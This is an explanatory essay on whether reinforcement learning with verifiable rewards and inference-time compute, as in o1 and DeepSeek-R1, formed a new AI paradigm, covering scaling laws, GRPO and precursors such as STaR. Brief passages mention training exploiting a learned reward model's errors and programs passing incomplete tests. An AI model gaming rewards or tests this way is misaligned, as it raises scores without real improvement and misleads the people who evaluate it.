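# Whether Reinforcement Learning and Inference-Time Compute Were New AI Paradigms

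## How reasoning models differ from the language models before them

A reasoning model is a large language model trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Until then, language models had improved mainly because developers spent more computing power on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. o1 also improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation on each answer. OpenAI had found new quantities to scale up, but as far as outsiders can tell, the algorithms were largely familiar. Commentators disagree about whether this makes a new paradigm, partly because of the evidence and partly because the word can refer to what developers scale, to the underlying ideas, or to the kind of system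 that results.

### Pretraining and its scaling laws

In pretraining, developers split a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. After each batch of text, an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model. It can plausibly continue almost any text, including half-finished algebra, but its training rewarded resemblance to existing text and included no check on whether the algebra was right.

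The loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with a well-chosen model size and enough data, the loss followed a power law in training compute C:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a fitted constant. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute (2^20), if the curve held that far. A fitted curve of this kind is a scaling law. The trends spanned more than six orders of magnitude, and the depth or width of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models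 and not as universal theorems. Still, they let a developer estimate what a larger budget would buy before spending it.

Researchers took longer to settle how to divide training compute between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into N. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. Their test model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on about four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter). It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Developers have since deliberately gone far past 20 tokens per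 parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model with a great deal of training is cheap to run. They were treating computation at the time of use as an expense to keep down.

### Chain of thought

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it produces, whatever the token. If it has to answer at once, it uses the same amount of computation on a simple sum as on an olympiad problem. It can use more by first writing out intermediate text, called a chain of thought. Each token of this text adds another pass through the network, and each pass can draw on all the text so far.

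In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got language models to write out their reasoning by prompting alone. They put eight worked examples before each question given to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM then set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had special training and a separate verifier.

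Another way to use more inference-time compute, meaning computation when a model is in use, is to sample many answers and keep the most common one. Noam Brown of OpenAI reports in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that this majority voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on the harder MATH benchmark. Inference-time compute could therefore improve accuracy somewhat before o1, but the gains from majority voting flatten before 100 samples.

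### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Unlike prompting and voting, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model's parameters. The model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name two months after o1 appeared. Chatbot developers already used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the same objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for any other. In a single paragraph, the paper called the method both novel and a simplified form of existing approaches, the same two views that are at odds in the dispute about o1.

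OpenAI has never fully published how it trained o1. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, but gives few other details. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, a decision it attributed in part to competitive advantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek did document how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, first in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released in January, and then in a peer-reviewed account published in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders can only guess how closely o1's training resembled R1-Zero's.

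DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual training on example answers before reinforcement learning. In each step of reinforcement learning, the model received a problem in a fixed template, with instructions to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another, but no instructions on how to reason. The model then produced sixteen answers, which differed because it picked each token at random according to its own probabilities. A program scored mathematics answers by comparing the final result with a reference answer, and programming answers by running the code against test cases. Answers that followed the template earned a further reward, with equal weight. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for these tasks because, in its experience, large-scale training ends up exploiting such a model's errors, which raises scores without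 improving the answers.

Suppose that four of the sixteen answers are correct, and leave the template reward aside. The rewards are then four ones and twelve zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each answer gets a weight, its "advantage", equal to its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
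- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update applies an answer's weight to every token in it. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of each of the four correct answers more likely in that order, with a strength of 1.73, and those of each of the twelve wrong answers less likely, with a strength of 0.58. The total upward and downward weights are equal apart from rounding (4 × 1.73 ≈ 12 × 0.58). The formula also limits the update in two ways. It removes the incentive for further change once an answer's probability has moved by more than a set ratio, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. In actual training, each step covered 32 problems and therefore 512 answers.

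The method does not grade individual steps, so a blunder in a correct answer gets the same +1.73 as everything around it, and a sound argument in a wrong answer gets −0.58. Over millions of answers, however, the kinds of step that appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones become more probable. The method also relies on the base model to produce some correct answers. If all sixteen answers to a problem are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean, all the weights are zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek therefore credits pretraining, with its large share of mathematics and code, with supplying plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning can select.

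*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced this group-relative update, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to save computing resources. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each answer's score with the prediction of a value model, a second network about as large as the one being trained. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's average score instead. When DeepSeek later compared the two algorithms on a small model, PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO was therefore more convenient and used fewer resources, but it would be hard to base a claim of fundamental novelty on that.

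Other researchers soon altered the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation doubles the differences between rewards when half the answers are correct, but roughly quadruples them when only one in sixteen is. This gives very easy and very hard problems more influence, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls a difficulty bias. The original formula also averages over the tokens of each answer, so the longer a wrong answer is, the smaller the penalty on each token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) warned that this may make wrong answers progressively longer, and proposed a corrected version that differs from GRPO by a term or two.

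### What the training did to R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, during which it generated about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. The model's average accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew longer throughout training, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and one intermediate version stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and went back over its steps.

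DeepSeek presents this as a model discovering for itself that longer reasoning improves its answers. That interpretation calls for some caution, because at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The sharpest rise in "wait" came at about the same time, after step 8,000. The length bias that Liu and colleagues found may also explain some of the growth in length, but it cannot explain the gain in accuracy, since making a wrong answer longer does not make it correct.

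Lambert and colleagues had already used the same kind of reward to train Tulu 3, with far smaller effects. Their model with 8 billion parameters went from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K. It trained on about 100,000 answers of at most 2,048 tokens. R1-Zero trained on some fifty times as many answers, with a length limit up to thirty-two times as high, and started from a much larger base model. Too much else differed for the comparison to isolate the effect of scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) looks back on the Tulu 3 stage as a small-scale run and a precursor of models like R1.

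R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese in one chain of thought, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, with additional rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME problems, hardly more than R1-Zero and about level with the 79.2% that OpenAI reported for the December 2024 version of o1. The extra rounds mostly improved instruction following and general conversation.

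### The o1 chart and the two new axes

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart with two panels, both showing accuracy on AIME with one answer per problem. The left panel plots accuracy against train-time compute, which here means the amount of reinforcement learning. The right panel plots it against test-time compute, another name for inference-time compute. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed the numbers from them.

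On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart means that

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

and hence that every tenfold increase in cost adds the same b percentage points. Suppose, to invent some figures, that ten times the compute takes a model from 40% to 55%. The next fifteen points cost another factor of ten, and so do the fifteen after that, so 85% costs a thousand times as much as 40%. Nor can the line continue indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%. Over a wide enough range it bends into an S.

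Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) that many readers had interpreted such charts too favorably. Needing to multiply compute for each constant gain is typical of brute force. Ord pointed to experiments in which a model attempted each problem up to thousands of times and kept the best solution. Those results also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 does better than brute force, but a chart without numbers offers little evidence of that. He is right about the chart, but his point is weaker as a criticism of reasoning models in particular, since pretraining requires compute to grow in much the same way. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by only about 11%.

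Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute are easy to confuse because o1 introduced them together, but they differ most plainly in when they cost money. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, and every later answer benefits. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 hours of processor time, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. Spread over 100 million questions, that is a fifth of a cent per question. Inference-time compute costs money at every use. One extra cent of computation per question would cost $1 million over those 100 million questions and another $1 million over the next 100 million.

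Inference-time compute can be adjusted for each problem. Someone with a single valuable problem can use much more compute on it without retraining the model, and can combine a long chain of thought with older techniques. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 AIME, the earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The range of compute used per problem has since widened considerably. According to Brown, a ChatGPT query without reasoning used to cost less than a cent, while o1 works for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Software that coordinates models on a long task now runs for days or weeks.

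The effects of reinforcement learning and inference-time compute are hard to separate in practice. Reinforcement learning lengthened R1-Zero's answers, so later versions of the model had more training and used more computation per answer. A curve of accuracy against training steps therefore mixes the two effects. The left panel of the o1 chart may also mix them, since OpenAI did not say whether it held answer length fixed.

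By late 2026, reinforcement learning and adjustable inference-time compute were routine. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from outside the largest laboratories whose training ended with RLVR and a variant of GRPO. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 reported results at different levels of "reasoning effort", and in September 2026 the company still described its work on GPT-6 Astra in terms of pretraining data and grading during reinforcement learning.

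## The view that a new scaling axis is a new paradigm

On one view, reasoning models are a new paradigm if developers began scaling something different after o1, even if every algorithm involved was old. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out this view in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%, and Amodei wanted to show that US restrictions on chip exports to China still made sense. He therefore had to explain how a Chinese company could come close to the best American models for less money without having fundamentally changed the economics of AI.

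### Amodei's three kinds of progress

Amodei starts with movement along a scaling curve: if nothing else changes, spending more on training gives smoothly better results. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. As a formula,

share solved (%) = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(cost in millions of dollars)

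Developers can also shift the curve by improving the design of the network or running it more efficiently on the chips. An innovation that doubles efficiency would cut the price of the 40% model to $5 million. A company that kept spending $10 million would get a model that solves about 46%, since 20 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 6. Amodei observes that companies typically choose the better model over the saving. He says they often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times, and guesses that costs fall about fourfold a year.

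Amodei keeps the phrase "shifting the paradigm" for rarer occasions, when what developers scale "changes a bit" or when they add a new type of scaling to training. From 2020 to 2023, developers mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024, reinforcement learning that trains models to write chains of thought became a new focus. In the invented example, the share of tasks solved would now depend on both the pretraining budget and the reinforcement learning budget, and a developer could raise it by increasing only the second.

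This view sets a low bar for a new paradigm. Amodei notes that DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, already had the tiny amount of reinforcement learning typical of models before the "reasoning paradigm shift". Developers were therefore already using reinforcement learning before the shift, but they then began to use it to teach reasoning and found it worthwhile to spend far more on it.

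### Why Amodei ranked V3 above R1

Amodei called V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting. DeepSeek had released V3 about a month before the essay, and on some important tasks it came close to the best American models at a much lower training cost. Amodei credited this to engineering advances in two areas. DeepSeek had improved how the model manages its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token. It had also taken "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, further than others had. R1 added reinforcement learning to V3 and, in Amodei's judgement, essentially replicated o1, probably very cheaply.

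V3 was inventive but only shifted an existing curve. Amodei even thought its training cost was on trend. If costs fall fourfold a year and V3 was about a factor of two behind year-old American models, it would be normal for V3 to cost eight times less to train than they did. R1 was less inventive than V3 but belonged to the new paradigm. In this usage, "paradigm" refers to the source of a model's improvement, not to how inventive its makers had to be.

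Opening a paradigm may still take invention. R1 came after o1, which had taken OpenAI much longer to develop. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after o1's release, Brown described years of research, much of which had not worked out. Lightman had doubted that a model that only predicts the next token would ever go back and correct itself, but he changed his mind when he read chains of thought in which it did.

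Amodei's ranking also leaves out R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained without any example answers. A reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the team behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, and asked whether the big laboratories already knew the result or Amodei was playing it down. He had an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and export controls are easier to defend if R1 was a cheap copy. But he was right about the low cost. DeepSeek later priced R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at $202,000, while Amodei says Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

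### Its own curve, limits and cheap early gains

If reinforcement learning were just a more efficient substitute for pretraining, it would belong with the innovations that shift the curve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 2025) is better evidence against this than o1's unnumbered chart. It describes pretraining and reasoning as "two complementary paradigms" and compares a model from each with the older GPT-4o. The first was GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pretrained model, which had ten times the pretraining of its predecessors according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The second was o3-mini, a small reasoning model, run at its high setting.

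| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU (multilingual questions) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. The reasoning model, o3-mini, was far ahead in mathematics, level with GPT-4o on multilingual questions and well behind GPT-4o on one of the two coding tests. A general gain in efficiency should have raised scores in roughly the same pattern as extra pretraining did, but o3-mini's scores followed a different one. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size and other training, and o3-mini also used more computation per answer. Still, o3-mini is hard to describe as a model further along the scaling curve that led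 to GPT-4.5.

The limits on scaling also differ, at least in part. OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that the constraints on scaling o1's approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, but did not list them. One constraint is the supply of suitable tasks, since RLVR needs problems with checkable answers, whereas pretraining can use almost any text. *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* (Morris, 2025) calls the existing approach of building many training environments at once messy and complicated. It proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to predict ordinary web text, so that they could learn to reason from more than mathematics and code. For inference-time compute, Brown points out in his lecture slides that delay eventually becomes the bottleneck, because the tokens in a chain of thought must be generated one after another. Parallel attempts take less time but use compute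 less efficiently.

When the podcast's hosts asked what constrained inference-time compute, however, the o1 team mostly described familiar difficulties. Brown compared it to the years of work between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when the idea was simple but hard to carry out at scale. Lightman said that many of the problems were engineering. Only Akkaya was more specific, saying that new tests were needed on which extra computation would make a difference.

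The third argument is that early progress was cheap. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models if they started from strong pretrained models. He expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated roughly when this period would end. If developers kept multiplying their reasoning training by ten every few months, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets within perhaps a year, and could then grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year.

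### What others meant by the word

OpenAI's researchers spoke of a paradigm from the start, but they didn't always mean the same thing by it. In the podcast, Akkaya called o1 a paradigm shift and "fundamentally different" from earlier language models, but she had just used the same term for ChatGPT because it gave the public a universal interface. Brown's point was closer to Amodei's. People were worried about the cost of pretraining and the supply of text, and o1 offered a "different dimension for scaling" that developers had hardly used.

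Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, had by then joined OpenAI. In his slides *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, from the months after o1's release, he defined scaling as moving along a continuous axis while expecting sustained improvement. His first paradigm is scaling next-word prediction, which began in 2018 and was still continuing. The second is scaling reinforcement learning on chains of thought, with the length of the model's reasoning as a further axis.

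Wei also explained why the first paradigm was not enough. Chains of thought give a model more computation for a hard question, but most reasoning on the internet omits the false starts and corrections that led to it. A model that imitates such text gets few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Reinforcement learning can reward recoveries that the model produces itself.

In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025), Ryan Kidd identified the new paradigm as inference-time compute alone, in which a model's performance reliably improves as it uses more compute at run time. Kidd works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He also remarked that chain of thought, even with reinforcement learning, "is not a new technology", and offered this as a possible reason why forecasts of human-level AI had moved by only about a year after o1 and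 o3.

Kidd could say both because he was interested in the consequences. In one earlier scenario for an AI catastrophe, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it. At its most expensive setting, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle. If the first human-level systems were that expensive to run, running that many copies would be much less plausible.

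In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy listed RLVR as one of six "paradigm changes" (Karpathy, 2025). He put the term in quotation marks and also applied it to a code editor and a Google image generator, so the label is weak evidence that RLVR was a new paradigm. His description of how training changed is more informative. According to Karpathy, developers at the start of 2025 built a model in three stages: pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. RLVR became a fourth major stage. It added so much capability per dollar that laboratories gave it compute they had meant for pretraining. They spent the year using up its "overhang", Karpathy's term for the gains that were available because so little had yet gone into it. Models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning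 runs became much longer.

Karpathy may be slightly wrong about the timing or size of this shift. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2025 by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pretraining.

The blog essay *the paradigm* (March 2025) instead treated broad pretraining followed by reinforcement learning towards a specific goal as a single paradigm. By that definition, o1 was a well-funded example. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, would be an earlier one, since it learned from human games before improving through reinforcement learning.

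### A new idea or a new place to spend money

The cheap early gains are the weakest evidence of novelty. On a logarithmic curve, going from $0.1 million to $1 million brings the same benefit as going from $100 million to $1 billion, but the first step costs an extra $0.9 million and the second an extra $900 million. Any technique with logarithmic returns therefore looks cheap before anyone has spent much on it. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* attributes the rapid growth in reinforcement learning to this kind of low starting point.

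Karpathy argues that nobody had spent the money before because the older stages after pretraining were short, whereas automatic checking gave an objective reward that allowed much longer optimisation. He calls such rewards "non-gameable", which is too strong because a program can pass incomplete tests without being correct, but they are harder to game than a learned reward model. The base model also had to be good enough to produce some correct answers. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow cites open-source evidence that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining. Scaling reinforcement learning therefore became useful partly because developers had already scaled pretraining so far. This explains the timing without a great discovery in 2024, and it means the two scaling curves are not independent.

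A separate scaling curve is not enough to show a new paradigm. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that performance improved smoothly with model size, data and compute, and all three belonged to one paradigm. A defender of the view can answer that model size and data serve the same training objective, next-token prediction, while RLVR rewards correct results. But reinforcement learning from human feedback had already changed the objective two years before o1. To distinguish o1 from both precedents, the defender has to argue that RLVR changed the objective and could also use several orders of magnitude more compute. The second point is an empirical finding, and Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes scaling laws for reinforcement learning as much messier than the highly standardized ones for pretraining, both in their form and in what they measure.

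The best candidate for a new idea in o1 is its generality. AlphaGo already gained a great deal from inference-time compute. Brown recalled in the podcast that it took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to play instantly. But its search method suited Go and failed in poker, which Brown had worked on. With o1, OpenAI had one method for using extra computation on many kinds of problem, though that method consisted largely of known parts. In *OpenAI o1*, written the day after the release, Romero (2024) was disappointed that OpenAI had apparently enhanced a two-year-old technique. He still announced a new paradigm because what mattered to him was that developers could scale the technique further.

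A separate scaling curve shows that there is a new place to spend money, but it doesn't show whether the idea behind it is new. The best reply is that the choice of what to scale matters more to a field than the origin of its algorithms, because it determines what researchers work on, what limits their progress and what they should expect next.

Brown's career is an example. In his slides he recalls that the annual contest between poker programs had turned into a competition to build bigger models. In 2015 Claudico, a program built by his team at Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (the game's standard forced bet) per 100 hands. The team then worked on planning during play, and its next program beat professionals in 2017. Planning was an old idea in game-playing programs, but poker researchers had been putting their effort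 into bigger models.

Computer chips went through a similar change when manufacturers moved to processors with several cores. Parallel computing was already decades old, but programmers now had to divide a program's work among cores to benefit from faster hardware, and anyone predicting performance had to count cores. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Laws* observes that anyone who judged processors mainly by clock speed would conclude that they had made no progress since the late 2000s.

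Wei describes such changes in AI research. Until about 2017, researchers took a dataset as given and competed to build a better model for it. Scaling moved their attention to the data, made teams larger and left the field short of hard tests. Most of OpenAI worked on o1. RLVR continued the change by making checkable tasks scarce. Brown argues that researchers should also measure models differently, plotting scores against compute or time, because a single score no longer means much. He says safety testers typically spend less than $100 on inference, although a state could easily spend $10 million on a dangerous task. A forecaster who followed only pretraining would miss that difference.

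The old agenda may partly return. In a comment on Kidd's post, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that much of the purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Laboratories would then spend their inference-time compute inside large training runs and release smaller, cheaper models at the end, which Branwen thought might look "surprisingly familiar". Researchers would still need different data and tests from those of 2023, which is enough for a paradigm in Amodei's sense but not for a new theory of how to build intelligence. Amodei did not claim such a theory, and in 2026 he said that reinforcement learning follows the same scaling hypothesis as pretraining.

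## The view that reasoning models are familiar methods at larger scale

Developers may have begun scaling something different in 2024 without having had a new idea. A useful standard for judging this comes from *Prosaic AI Alignment*, a November 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want). He defined "prosaic AGI" as general AI that can replicate human behaviour, but whose development reveals no "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" and no "unknown unknowns". Whether or not reasoning models amount to general AI, one can ask if building them required a fundamentally new idea about intelligence.

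Christiano expected the builders of prosaic AGI to find out which approach worked, fill in many details of design and training, and gather experimental data, but he did not count any of this as a fundamentally new idea. He treated even large decisions about a network's architecture as details. He had in mind systems for which researchers could already write some code and say that it might work, given enough computing power and some fiddling with the settings.

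### What Christiano expected

Christiano thought that developers would most likely train prosaic superhuman AI by reinforcement learning, because extending other approaches to superhuman performance would require new ideas. He worried that nobody knew how to make reinforcement learning serve human wishes rather than "some concrete and easily-calculated reward signal", which is the kind of signal RLVR uses.

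His examples, however, were a system that learns to play games and an automated company that maximises its profit. Neither involved a model first trained to predict a vast body of text. Relative to these examples, the success of pretraining between 2018 and 2023 was surprising, and o1 was a return to the expected approach.

In the essay, Christiano also imagined forcing someone in 1990 to write down a concrete way that AGI might work. He thought this person could easily have put 10–20% of their probability on the cluster of methods he was calling prosaic. He thought the figure might have been 20–40% if the person had been asked what prosaic AGI would look like, which is an easier question because it assumes that no new ideas are necessary.

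Christiano guessed these percentages 26 years later for a hypothetical forecaster, so hindsight could easily have influenced them. The test is still useful because whether people could have specified a method in advance is harder to fudge than whether it feels new. A forecaster in 1990 could have described a neural network that learns by trial and reward, but hardly one that first reads trillions of words from the web, which was not yet open to the public. By this test too, the base model was harder to foresee than the reinforcement learning that developers later added to it.

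### Where the parts came from

Ronald Williams published the basic learning rule in 1992. A network chooses actions at random from its own probabilities, receives a reward, and makes the chosen actions more likely in proportion to that reward. Williams proved that, on average, these adjustments follow the gradient of the expected reward, without any information about how the reward is produced. Researchers call such methods policy gradients. He also showed that this holds after subtracting a baseline from every reward. The group average in GRPO serves the same purpose, so the core of R1-Zero's update is more than thirty years old.

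The closest precedent for applying this rule to a language model's reasoning is *STaR*, the "self-taught reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and showed it about ten worked examples. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a large set. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model until performance stopped rising.

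On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 72.5% with this method and 60.0% when trained to answer directly, without written reasoning. A model thirty times larger scored 73.0%. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without written reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues showed that their loop approximates a policy gradient. If x is a problem, y its correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the reasoning and answer that the model produces, the gradient of the expected number of correct answers is

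∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ]

with the sum running over all problems. The term 1(ŷ = y) equals one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. Discarding the wrong answers is therefore the same as multiplying their contribution by zero. With four correct answers out of sixteen, this formula gives the correct ones a weight of 1 and the wrong ones a weight of 0, where GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58.

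Like R1-Zero, STaR could not learn from a problem the model never solved. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and removing the hint from the training example. They acknowledged expert iteration as a precedent for the loop. In that earlier reinforcement learning technique, a fast "apprentice" repeatedly imitates a slower "expert".

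In each round, STaR produced one answer per problem, retried the wrong ones once with the hint, otherwise ignored them, and restarted training from the original model. R1-Zero also learned from its wrong answers and kept training the same model. But STaR already combined a language model, written reasoning, a reward for the final answer and an update that made successful reasoning more likely, so this approach had been tried before o1.

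Wei and colleagues traced training on written reasoning steps back to work from 2017. They found that their chain-of-thought prompts helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. For the largest GPT and PaLM models, the prompts more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K.

This pattern supports the view that scale made an existing technique useful, but another of their experiments shows that extra computation was not enough. They prompted a model to write dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem, and it performed about as well as it did with no chain of thought. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did not help either, so the model needed to write useful steps first and then use them to answer.

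Majority voting was also well established. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported that Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH with majority voting over 64 answers per problem. The middle-sized model, with 62 billion parameters, scored 43.4% with 256 answers per problem, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 33.6% with a single answer. Developers could therefore already trade model size for inference-time compute in 2022, although the smaller model used roughly thirty times as much computation per problem in this comparison.

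The gains from voting leveled off as more answers were sampled. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that 64 answers were enough for 97% of the accuracy that voting reached with many more. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), a paper from the month before o1's release, explains why with a proof. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of thought that lead to it. If δ is the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the next, the chance that a vote over n samples misses the most probable answer shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−nδ²/2). The vote therefore settles on that answer whether or not it is correct.

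Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time. With enough votes, the right answer will win almost every time. If the percentages are reversed, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is right. Raising that limit requires changing the model's probabilities, as training does. This was a good reason to combine voting with reinforcement learning, although both methods were old.

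Game-playing programs had already combined learning with computation during play. In 2017 Libratus, the successor to Brown's Claudico, beat four poker professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. That year DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. At each turn it searched possible continuations for a better move than its network had first suggested, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of that search. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

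Step-by-step verification is the last of the obvious precursors. Hunter Lightman, later a member of the o1 team, was the lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared two ways of training a model to judge solutions. Outcome supervision trains the model on whether the whole solution is correct, and process supervision trains it on whether each step is correct. When each model picked the best of 500 solutions, process supervision did clearly better at every amount of training data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such techniques, puts the improvement at about 8%. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the resulting accuracy on MATH as 78.2%, compared with the 50.3% that Minerva reached in 2022 with a different base model and simple voting.

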